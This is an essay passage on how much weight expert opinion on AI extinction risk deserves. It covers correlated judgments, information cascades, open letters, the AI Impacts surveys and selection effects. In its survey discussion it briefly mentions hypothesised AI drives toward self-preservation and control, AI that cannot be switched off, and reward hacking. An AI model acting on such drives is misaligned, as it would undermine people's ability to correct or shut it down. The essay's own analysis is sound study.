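| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

This formula applies to averages. The accuracy of a majority vote depends on more than the correlation between pairs of voters, but it can hit a similar ceiling. Suppose a thousand people all rely on the same body of evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time. Each person has a 70% chance of being right when the evidence points the right way and a 20% chance when it points the wrong way. Overall, each is right 60% of the time, as in Condorcet's example. But the majority is right only when the evidence points the right way, so its accuracy would stay at 80% even with another million voters.

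### When a follower's opinion adds something

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about a subject she can't judge herself. He finds five sources of evidence. She can compare the experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other. She can see how many other experts agree with each of them. She can ask people who are able to assess expertise, or rely on the credentials they award. She can look for interests and biases. She can also check track records, since someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happened on the day an astronomer predicted.

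Goldman thinks the second source, the number of experts who agree, is easy to misuse. Imagine a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Once you know what the guru thinks, what matters about a follower is this ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{guru asserts the claim, and it is true})}{P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{guru asserts the claim, and it is false})}$$

If a follower would repeat the guru's claim whether or not it was true, the probability of her agreeing is 1 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so her agreement adds no evidence, however many followers like her there are. Goldman requires only partial independence. If a follower would accept 95% of the guru's true claims but only 70% of his false ones, the ratio is about 1.36, and her agreement is weak evidence for the claim.

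Other philosophers have replied that followers' agreement is usually stronger evidence than Goldman's example suggests. David Coady, in *When Experts Disagree* (2006), points out that people choose whom to follow, and may be good at choosing. Suppose two gurus are rivals, and each follower independently has a 55% chance of picking the more reliable one. If one guru has ten more followers than the other, that gives a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favour of his being the more reliable, even if every follower afterwards repeats whatever he says. This is compatible with Goldman's ratio, which applies once you have taken into account whom the follower chose. An outsider often hasn't done that, and then the choice is new evidence.

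Jennifer Lackey argues in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that hardly anyone is like the perfect echo in Goldman's example. A person who relies on someone else's word normally still monitors it. A patient, for example, would stop believing her doctor if he contradicted himself or if his advice made her worse. If she still believes him, that is some evidence that neither has happened.

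In *Belief Dependence* (2019), David James Barnett (a philosopher, and not the Barnett of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*) proposes a different test, which is whether you should have expected the people to agree before you heard their views. If you could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would reach the same conclusion, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's belief. The less predictable their agreement was, the stronger the evidence. On this test, the beliefs of two people who have never met can be largely redundant, like the outputs of two calculators from the same factory, while colleagues who talk every day can still provide separate evidence if they often disagree.

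Barnett's test seems the most useful for an outsider, who rarely knows who persuaded whom but can often guess what someone will say. You can predict that someone who works for a charity that exists to prevent AI catastrophe will call the risk serious, so you learn less from their opinion than from that of someone who spent years arguing that the fear is silly and then changed their mind.

People's opinions can also depend on each other's when they don't all follow the same guru. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described how sensible people can end up copying each other, which economists call an information cascade. Suppose people say one after another whether they think a claim is true. Each has a private hint that is right 60% of the time, and knows what earlier people said but not what their hints were. If the first two both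 say yes, the third should say yes even if her own hint points to no, because two hints outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have said yes whatever her hint was, so he should say yes as well, and so should everyone after him. If the first two disagree, their hints cancel and the process starts again with the third person.

The crowd therefore settles on whatever the first matching pair said. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.36 and both are wrong with probability 0.16, so the crowd ends up right with this probability:

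$$\frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.16} \approx 0.69$$

However many people join this cascade, they provide only as much evidence as two people would. Michael Cohen describes a similar process in which forum claims become accepted in stages without anyone checking them.

### Open letters

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) names some of the signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three leading AI companies, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible.

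The main trouble with an open letter is that it lists only the people who agreed. The Discovery Institute, which opposes mainstream evolutionary theory, has collected signatures from more than a thousand people with scientific training who are sceptical of Darwinism. In reply, the National Center for Science Education started a list of scientists who accept evolution and are named Steve or a variant such as Stephanie. It has more than 1,400 names, although only about 1% of Americans have such a name. A thousand signatures can come from a tiny fraction of a profession or from most of it, and you can't tell which from the letter alone.

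Signatures on a letter also tend to depend on one another. Organisers usually recruit famous people first because others will follow them, so a later signatory may sign mainly because Hinton is worried. Such a signature adds little to Hinton's own by Goldman's reasoning, though by Coady's it shows that the signatory considers Hinton worth following.

The 2023 statement commits its signatories to less than people sometimes infer. It gives no probability and recommends no particular policy. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could sincerely sign it, since 1% would be an enormous risk.

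Still, the letter is strong evidence against the claim that no serious AI scientist worries about extinction. A few names are enough to refute that, however the organisers found them. Some of the names were also hard to predict. Hinton, for example, spent decades building neural networks and had no obvious reason to embarrass his own field. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Bengio signed too, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as giving a 20% probability of a catastrophic outcome. LeCun dismisses the fear, so similar training and work on the same methods don't dictate the answer. An outsider who quotes Hinton and Bengio should also mention that LeCun disagrees.

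Collections of interviews have the same weakness as letters. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk, filmed 22 current and former employees of the leading AI companies and has released 12 of the interviews. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania (*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were most likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented.

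Self-selection can change survey results a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to a public event at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad fell in the 40% to 60% band. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on almost the same question in 2023. The two questions differed in wording and answer format, and AI advanced in the two years between them, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend an event on this subject.

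### What AI researchers say when someone asks them

A survey can improve on a letter because the organisers decide whom to ask. The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which went to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

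AI Impacts collected the answers for its newest survey wave in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The project's website describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be an error, since the 2023 wave was much larger. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

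The surveys have three versions of the question about extinction, and each respondent gets one at random. The general version is about how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version limits the question to the next 100 years, and the third limits it to outcomes that result from human inability to control advanced AI. In the newest wave, the median answer to the general version was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, compared with 5% and 16.2% in 2023. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

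Researchers' median estimate of the risk doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises just above half. The newest figure for that share is 51%.

These answers support part of the "broad consensus" that the treaty proposal claims. Most respondents think the risk is large enough to matter, and Portfolio reports that 72% want more safety research. They disagree about what else should be done. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

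The data are also old for such a fast-moving subject, and they probably under-represent people at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less at conferences. A newer poll by the publication Cybernews is too small to make up for these weaknesses. It covered 103 published researchers in October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* on the Romanian site Playtech. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 9.7% expected an extremely negative effect.

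### Did the questions or the funders produce the answer?

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys say the questions lead people towards alarm. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part after reading the 2023 questions. He thought many came from a "doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

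Critics of the survey also point to AI Impacts' funders, which include Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both have supported work on existential risk from AI, so someone who dislikes the results can suspect that AI Impacts wrote the questions to please its donors, or that people who share the donors' fears were more willing to respond.

Grace replies to most of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Half of the respondents also considered everyday harms such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. She says funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone. Much of the budget goes on paying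 respondents about $50 each, to attract people who don't care about the subject.

Her best evidence is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. People with a strong prior interest in the subject were at most 10.3% of respondents, so it is hard to see how committed activists could have produced the result.

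This answers the charge that activists flooded the survey, but the people who answered may still differ from the 85% or 90% who didn't. AI Impacts checked some characteristics and found that women were less likely to respond in 2023 and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. That would bias the results towards extremes, though only about one in ten of the researchers were women. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond but gave higher risk estimates, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody can check the opinions of people who never replied, so the newest wave shows for certain only that about 760 published AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more. That is far too many to call a fringe, but only about 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to.

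The criticism of the framing is harder to dismiss, because AI Impacts' own results show that wording matters. In 2023 the median answer was 10% when the question asked about losing control of AI, and 5% for the other two versions. But losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The answers about timing are stranger. Researchers in the newest wave gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the date for the automation of every occupation at 2098, even though occupations consist of tasks.

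People who say 5% may also mean something far smaller. Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that she knows of only one case of this, and that someone who really meant one in a million would more naturally round to 0% or 1% than to 5%. Her reply is reasonable, but an outsider still shouldn't put much weight on the difference between 5% and 10% if a change of format can move answers that far.

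Grace accepts much of this. She calls the researchers' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and says it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She defends the surveys mainly because they show that people were wrong to assume nobody working on AI was worried. That is a much more modest use of the surveys than many headlines make.

### A survey with a different question

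A larger survey seems at first to contradict the one by AI Impacts. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that most worried them, and only 3% named an existential risk. The team argues that surveys asking for the probability of a catastrophe hide the uncertainty and variety of scientific opinion. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers "our survey suggests not".

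Her conclusion doesn't follow from the data. A homeowner may worry most about damp and still think there is a 5% chance of a fire. The most common worry in the survey, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of answers. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, and the alignment and control of AI, a separate category, in another 4%. AI Impacts' respondents also worry more about everyday problems. In the newest wave, 83% said AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

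AI Impacts argues that its method is better, noting that O'Donovan's team had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded a fifth of completed surveys. AI Impacts has an obvious interest in the comparison, but a low response rate is a weakness in either survey. The two sets of results are compatible, because many AI researchers think a catastrophe is possible but few think about it most of the time.

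### How many independent opinions is that?

Even a perfect survey would measure only what researchers think. A larger sample estimates their average opinion more precisely, but it doesn't make that opinion more accurate if they share the same mistakes. If the correlation between respondents' errors is 0.1, the 1,489 answers in the newest wave provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones, and so do the 2,778 in the previous wave.

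Nobody knows the true correlation between researchers' errors, and it can't be worked out from their answers. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of researchers' answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. With a spread that wide, many of them must be badly wrong, but averaging can remove that kind of error. If everyone were also 20 percentage points too high or too low for the same reason, the spread would be the same.

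Grace's finding about people who had hardly thought about the subject is good evidence that activists didn't skew the survey, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who hadn't examined the arguments. They may have been repeating a number they had heard, possibly from coverage of an earlier AI Impacts survey, in which case their answers would be like late decisions in a cascade. People who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, and Severin Field's smaller survey of AI experts also found more concern among those who knew the safety arguments. Forecasting tournaments, in which organisers score people's predictions, give a better idea of who is accurate.

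The paper on language models describes an extreme case of dependence. Its researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and the typical answer was about 10%. Developers train these models on much of the same text, probably including news reports about the AI Impacts surveys, so hardly anyone would count them as 241 more experts who agree with those surveyed. Agreement among researchers who attended the same universities and read the same papers has the same problem to a lesser degree.

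### Sceptics count each other too

The correction that reduces a thousand worried researchers to ten independent opinions also applies to the sceptics, so it doesn't justify siding with them. Sceptical researchers learned from each other too, and many have watched earlier predictions about AI fail. If that experience is a poor guide to the next decade, it will mislead everyone who shares it. Sceptics also repeat each other's arguments, such as the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

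Suppose 600 researchers believe a claim and 400 reject it, and that errors within each camp have a correlation of 0.1. As a rough guide, the believers are then equivalent to 9.85 independent opinions and the sceptics to 9.78, so the majority almost disappears. Someone who corrected for correlation only in the larger camp would compare about 10 believers with 400 sceptics, and would wrongly conclude that the sceptics had a majority of forty to one.

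Opinions in one camp may be more closely correlated than in the other. With correlations of 0.2 among the believers and 0.05 among the sceptics, the effective numbers would be about 5 and 19. People who call AI safety an echo chamber are implicitly claiming a difference like this. The claim has some merit for people who work full-time on existential risk, a small community with shared funders and forums. It fits the AI Impacts respondents much less well, since those who gave high estimates and those who gave low ones publish at the same conferences and mostly have the same kind of training.

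Barnett's question, whether one could have predicted the agreement, applies to sceptics too. We learn about as little from one more sceptic calling the extinction thesis far-fetched as from one more safety researcher calling it urgent. We learn more when *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written by three critics, accepts that reward hacking is a real concern, because nobody would have guessed that from the title.

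## Why do the people who know the arguments best mostly accept them?

Most people who have studied the arguments for AI catastrophe in depth think the risk is serious. Perhaps the arguments are good, and anyone who followed them would agree. But this group is also self-selected, because people who found the first arguments they met promising kept reading, while people who found them silly stopped. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when something related to the question filters the people or papers one sees. Correlated opinions are a separate problem, because a filter can produce agreement even among people whose mistakes are unrelated.

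### How a long argument filters its audience

The economist Philip Trammell described how this happens in a blog post, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, which Noosphere89 (2025) quotes in a LessWrong post of the same name. Someone hears an unusual claim, such as that AI-safety research is the best use of charitable money or that Sikhism is true, and a first round of arguments for it. If the arguments don't impress her, she leaves. Otherwise, she explains what still bothers her, an advocate replies with a second round, and the process repeats.

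In Trammell's model, an argument's apparent strength is its true strength plus a random error. Even a weak argument will impress a few people by chance, and only those people hear the next one. After several rounds, most of the remaining listeners believe the claim, even if most people in a random group would reject it after hearing all the arguments.

Trammell finds the effect more disturbing when the case is a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose an argument has ten steps and its conclusion needs all of them. At each step, a random 90% of the people who hear it accept it, and the rest leave. Of 1,000 people who start, 387 hear the tenth step and 349 accept it. So 90% of those who heard the whole argument believe the conclusion. But if all 1,000 had to sit through every step, the share who accepted all ten would be much lower:

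$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Suppose a sceptic left at step four. Of the 729 people who heard that step, 656 accepted it, so 90% of those who have considered her objection think she is wrong. The 651 sceptics are a clear majority of the original audience, but they left for ten different reasons, and no reason convinced more than a tenth of the people who considered it. The believers can honestly say that they have looked at every objection and that hardly anyone who knows the subject finds any of them convincing.

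The 35% figure depends on people's reactions to different steps being unrelated. If the same 100 stubborn people would reject every step, the other 900 would accept all ten, so 90% would believe the conclusion if everyone were made to listen. Real audiences are probably somewhere in between. The example also assumes that the whole case depends on one chain of arguments, but someone who rejects one argument for a claim may accept the claim because of another.

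Charlie Steiner, a LessWrong reader, doubted that people stop at the first bad step. He suggested they engage with all the arguments to different degrees and give up when they get fed up with the whole subject. He didn't think this made much difference, and he seems to be right, since the people who stay would still be those who liked what they had heard.

### The same pattern around a true claim

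The same arithmetic applies if the claim is true. Suppose all ten steps are correct, but each is hard enough that 10% of listeners misunderstand it and leave. Among those who heard everything, 90% will still agree, and there will still be many sceptics whose objections look wrong to nearly everyone who has considered them. So a critic can't refute AI safety by pointing out that a filter exists.

What the filter does is weaken the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people accept each step of a sound argument 95% of the time and each step of an unsound one 85% of the time. If you pick someone who has already reached the tenth step and she accepts it, the likelihood ratio is only 0.95 divided by 0.85, or about 1.1. If you pick someone at random, have her listen to the whole argument, and she accepts all ten steps, the ratio is much higher:

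$$\frac{0.95^{10}}{0.85^{10}} \approx \frac{0.60}{0.20} \approx 3$$

It would therefore help to know how many people started on the argument and gave up. On these numbers, 60% of people who start on a sound argument end up believing it, compared with 20% for an unsound one. But nobody keeps a record of the people who start reading about AI risk and stop.

Noosphere89 adds that in some subjects, such as theoretical physics, a few people are far more able than everyone else and may see that something is true long before others can follow the reasoning. To an outsider, such a group looks much like one that has filtered out people who disagree and ended up wrong, since both will say that their critics don't understand the argument.

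Another reader, Raemon, had been wary of AI risk because the case was complicated and a clever argument can persuade people of something false. Over four years Raemon became more convinced, partly by reading the critics, who often didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that this is evidence, but only weak evidence. Because of the filter, a believer would get the same impression whether or not the argument was right. A critic who stopped at step three won't discuss step seven, and anyone who accepts step three will think the critic's objection to it is poor. Critics who have followed the whole argument are a better test. Raemon thinks there are now some, and that their objections may change what people should do about AI but don't show that it is safe.

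### When a bad first step helps

Weak early steps can protect later ones from criticism, according to 1a3orn, another pseudonymous writer whose comments Noosphere89 reproduces. Suppose the first step in the example drove away 70% of listeners instead of 10%, and the other nine steps stayed the same. Then 129 people would reach the tenth step instead of 387, and about 13 would reject it instead of nearly 40. Only a third as many people could then explain what is wrong with the tenth step, even though it is no better.

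1a3orn compares this to the emails that offer a share of a fortune in return for a small advance payment. The story is so implausible that sensible people delete it at once, which saves the swindler from wasting time on people who would later see through it. A rude leader can have a similar effect on a movement, because fewer people bother to read him and he can then boast that nobody has refuted his arguments. Even if nobody plans it, belief systems that put newcomers off may last longer because they attract fewer refutations.

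This is a hypothesis, and 1a3orn offers no measurements to support it. It could apply to AI safety, since a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will put off some readers who would have made good critics of its technical chapters. But a true claim with tactless advocates would also attract few refutations. The lack of a refutation is therefore little evidence for a claim until you know that capable people have tried to refute it.

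### The paradox of expert opinion

Trammell's listeners make random errors, but *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a LessWrong post by a contributor called Emrik, argues that experts would be a biased sample even if they were perfectly rational and started with the same assumptions and values. The bias arises if people come across different evidence by chance, choose the field where research seems most worthwhile, and find a field more worthwhile the more they believe its premises.

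For example, suppose 1,000 people think there is a 50% chance that some new danger is real, and each gets a private hint that is right 60% of the time. Those who get a worrying hint raise their estimate to 60% and go to work on the danger, while the rest lower theirs to 40% and choose another career. About 600 people enter the field if the danger is real and about 400 if it isn't. In both cases everyone in the field thinks the danger is probably real, and nobody has reasoned badly. A poll of the field would therefore give the same result whether or not the danger is real, which means it would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

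One reader objected that rational people with the same starting assumptions can't keep disagreeing once they know each other's opinions, as the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Emrik replied that people would have to share all their beliefs faster than they formed new ones. In the example, the 1,000 people could almost settle the question by pooling their hints, but the ones who chose other careers don't come to the field's conferences.

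Another reader disputed Emrik's example of string theory, an unproven theory of fundamental physics, on the grounds that physicists reliably reach a consensus once they have good evidence. The paradox does matter less when study produces evidence strong enough to overturn whatever people believed when they entered the field. Selection is also a minor problem when newcomers have no opinion on the question. Few people become oceanographers because of their views on salinity, for example. Neither condition holds for the extinction thesis, because no experiment can settle it yet and many people enter the field because they already fear that it is true.

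Selection also affects how debates sound. Emrik doesn't believe in homeopathy, but expects that a homeopath would seem much more technically literate in a public debate. The people who have spent longest on a subject are mostly its supporters, and they usually have the most polished arguments.

### Do philosophers of religion believe because of what they studied?

Emrik's other example is the existence of God. The post reports that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the PhilPapers survey, which asks academic philosophers about the main philosophical questions. These figures are accurate for one large group of 1,803 respondents. In that group, 295 people (16%) accepted or leaned towards theism, including 70 of the 101 specialists in philosophy of religion (69%).

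Other counts differ a little. Skeptic Ink's *80 of specialists believe in god* (2013) gets its higher figure from the 2009 survey, apparently by leaving out everyone who chose neither theism nor atheism. De Cruz's *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (2018) compares the 2009 results for leading departments with two of her earlier surveys, the first done with Johan De Smedt, and adds a new survey.

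| Survey | Philosophers of religion | Theists among them | Theists among other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers, leading departments | 47 | 72.3% | 11.6% |
| De Cruz and De Smedt, published 2016 | 271 | 73.1% | 23.9% |
| De Cruz, 2017 | 119 | 60.5% | 15% |
| De Cruz, 2018 | 139 | 61.1% | not surveyed |

The field is small, so some people probably answered more than one of these surveys, but the gap is far too big to be an accident. Skeptic Ink gives two possible explanations: people who study the subject find good reasons to believe in God, or people who already believe choose to study it. The blogger strongly suspects the second.

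A contributor to the PhilPapers forum noted in 2009 that this was by far the largest gap between specialists and other philosophers, and that the next largest were in decision theory, the philosophy of physics and the philosophy of mathematics. Upbringing can't explain all of these gaps, because parents don't raise their children to believe a particular theory of time. But students may still choose a specialism because they like the theories that are popular in it.

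De Cruz asked her 139 respondents why they had specialised. Religious upbringing or identity motivated 43.9% of them, and philosophical interest motivated 33.1%. Only 7.2% said they wanted to defend or spread their views. Many respondents, then, already believed before they studied the subject.

The changes in belief are harder to interpret. De Cruz counted 17 people who had moved from religious belief to non-belief and 13 who had moved the other way. Of the 33 current atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been believers (36%, though the paper prints 33%), while 11 of the 85 current theists had once been atheists or agnostics (13%). It looks as if studying the arguments tends to turn people into atheists.

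Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, points out that most of the respondents were theists, which must affect how one reads the numbers. Sorting people by what they believed at the start shows why, assuming that everyone De Cruz doesn't list as having changed sides began with the view they hold now.

| | Now theist | Now atheist or agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Began as a believer | 74 | 12 |
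| Began as a non-believer | 11 | 21 |

Of the 86 who began as believers, 14% lost their belief, while 34% of the 32 who began as non-believers became theists. These rates reverse the apparent advantage for atheism, which arose because there were so many more believers who could change their minds. The balance of opinion also hardly moved, from 73% believers at the start to 72% theists now. Skeptic Ink reports another analysis of De Cruz's data, which found that the ratio of theists to non-theists was even higher before they encountered the philosophy of religion. That analysis also concluded that selection was the better explanation.

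We can't infer from the 14% or the 34% how the arguments would affect a random reader, because the survey could reach only people who stayed in the field. Believers who lose their faith may also lose interest in the subject, and atheists who come to believe in God have a new reason to stay. The figures do suggest that most of the theist majority existed before the respondents had studied the arguments in depth.

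Studying the arguments still changed some minds. One of De Cruz's respondents became an atheist after reading David Hume's *Dialogues* at university. Another began as an atheist, investigated many arguments, and came to think those for God were stronger. In an earlier survey, De Cruz asked philosophers to rate arguments about God's existence. According to First Things' *Arguments for Believers*, she first thought the results mainly showed that people favoured arguments for what they already believed, but a more detailed analysis persuaded her that specialising also affected many of the ratings.

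De Cruz argues that self-selection alone gives a philosopher no reason to revise her views, since being a Christian doesn't make someone worse at philosophy. That is fair for a philosopher who can examine the arguments herself, but less reassuring for an outsider who can only count how many philosophers accept them.

### What AI experts know about AI safety

The best direct evidence on knowledge and concern about AI is a small survey. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. He asked how well they knew various concepts from AI safety and ordinary machine learning, and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

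Respondents who thought future AI systems would be tools without their own goals were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". In the opposing view, AI is an "uncontrollable agent", advanced systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

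These results fit a spectrum of opinion as well as they fit the two distinct worldviews Field describes. Correlated answers don't show that people fall into two groups, any more than the correlation between height and weight does. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

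The less concerned respondents were also less familiar with safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The correlation between knowing this concept and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer.

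The difference was bigger for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew the concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only 23% of respondents knew it that well, so the 15% is three or four people.

The survey's abstract understates what the experts knew. It reports that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, in unknown proportions, which leaves 16% who knew a little about it. People can also understand an idea without knowing what safety researchers call it. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with the term, 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

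Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, and most of them came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey. The published percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, which would mean eight safety researchers. Their average answers to the nine statements are all exact sevenths, so they probably come from seven people. None of the seven can have agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all seven knew scalable oversight well, as seems likely, then over 20% of the other people who knew it well agreed with that statement, compared with 15% of everyone who did. The contrast with the 41% remains, but part of it comes from a few people who had chosen to work on AI safety.

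Field also ran a small experiment in which a computer assigned each participant one of four short readings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic forecast *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated the statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but neither this change nor the differences between the readings were statistically significant.

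He takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are resistant to change, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that size and answers this varied, a comparison of final ratings would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's ratings before and after would be more sensitive, but it could still miss a modest effect. We also shouldn't expect less than five minutes of reading to have the same effect as several years of study.

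### Three ways to get the same correlation

Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature, rather than because they disagree with it. If so, a sceptic who read more of it would probably worry more. But knowledge and worry would also be correlated if people who were already worried chose to read about AI safety and people who thought the danger was imaginary didn't. Field's safety researchers are an obvious example, because they applied for a fellowship on the subject.

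A third factor could also cause both the knowledge and the concern. Field cites the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical styles of thinking. People with an engineering style start from problems they can see in existing systems, while people with a philosophical style are willing to reason about very advanced systems that nobody has built. Someone with a philosophical style might enjoy reading safety theory and also find its conclusions plausible, even if the reading changed nothing. The data fit this fairly well, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Friends who worry about AI could have a similar effect, since they would both recommend the books and influence opinions.

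All three explanations are probably true to some extent. Selection must explain part of the agreement among people who work on AI safety, since many chose the work because they were worried. It's much less clear how strongly learning about the subject persuades other AI researchers. If it had a big effect, respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey who had hardly thought about the subject should have given a lower median estimate than the rest, but they didn't.

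### Sceptics and company staff are selected too

A sceptic who discounts the views of AI-safety researchers because of selection can't then treat other AI experts as neutral. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that, on religion, selection also shapes the philosophy profession as a whole, so the atheist majority among philosophers in general is weak evidence too. Selection affects machine-learning researchers in a similar way. A student who thought AI would be a disaster had a good reason to choose another career, so the people who build AI may be less worried than equally clever and knowledgeable people who don't.

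Published critics are also a filtered group. Most people who conclude that a danger is imaginary stop thinking about it, and only those who feel strongly spend years writing against the idea. Believers would therefore be likely to know the literature better than sceptics even if the sceptics were right. A safety researcher's complaint that critics haven't done the reading may be true, but it is weak evidence about who is correct.

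Resignations can create a selection effect at AI companies. Suppose a company hires 100 people, half of whom think its work is seriously dangerous. Each year 20% of the worried staff resign, and 5% of the others do. After five years, about 16 worried employees and 39 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 50% to 30% even though nobody has changed their mind. A journalist who surveyed the staff might conclude that people become less worried once they see the technology up close.

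Hiring can also select for people who are worried about AI. A company that advertises its concern about safety will attract worried applicants, and its safety team will be more worried than its sales department. An outsider who quotes company insiders, whether alarmed or calm, should find out who tends to join and who tends to leave.

### How to tell persuasion from selection

The cleanest test is to randomly assign who hears the arguments. Field's experiment had the right design but needed many more people and much more reading. AI Impacts has tried short arguments on members of the public. A better study of experts might involve paying several hundred AI researchers to spend a week on the strongest material from both camps, while a control group spends the week on something unrelated, and questioning everyone again six months later. The results would have to include people who gave up halfway,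 since leaving them out would bring back Trammell's filter.

Fellowships in AI safety could provide an easier test. They receive many more applications than they can accept, so an organiser could compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed. Both groups were interested enough to apply, so if the successful applicants became much more worried over the following year and the others didn't, the fellowship would probably be the cause. The fellows might still have been swayed by their new friends rather than by the arguments.

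Repeated surveys are more useful when the same people answer each time. If each survey draws a new sample, the average can change because different people have entered the field, even if nobody has changed their mind. PhilPapers publishes three comparisons of its 2009 and 2020 results: one for similar departments, one for the same departments and one for the same people. A survey that questioned the same AI researchers repeatedly could show whether concern usually comes before or after reading the safety literature. It would also have to keep track of people who leave the field.

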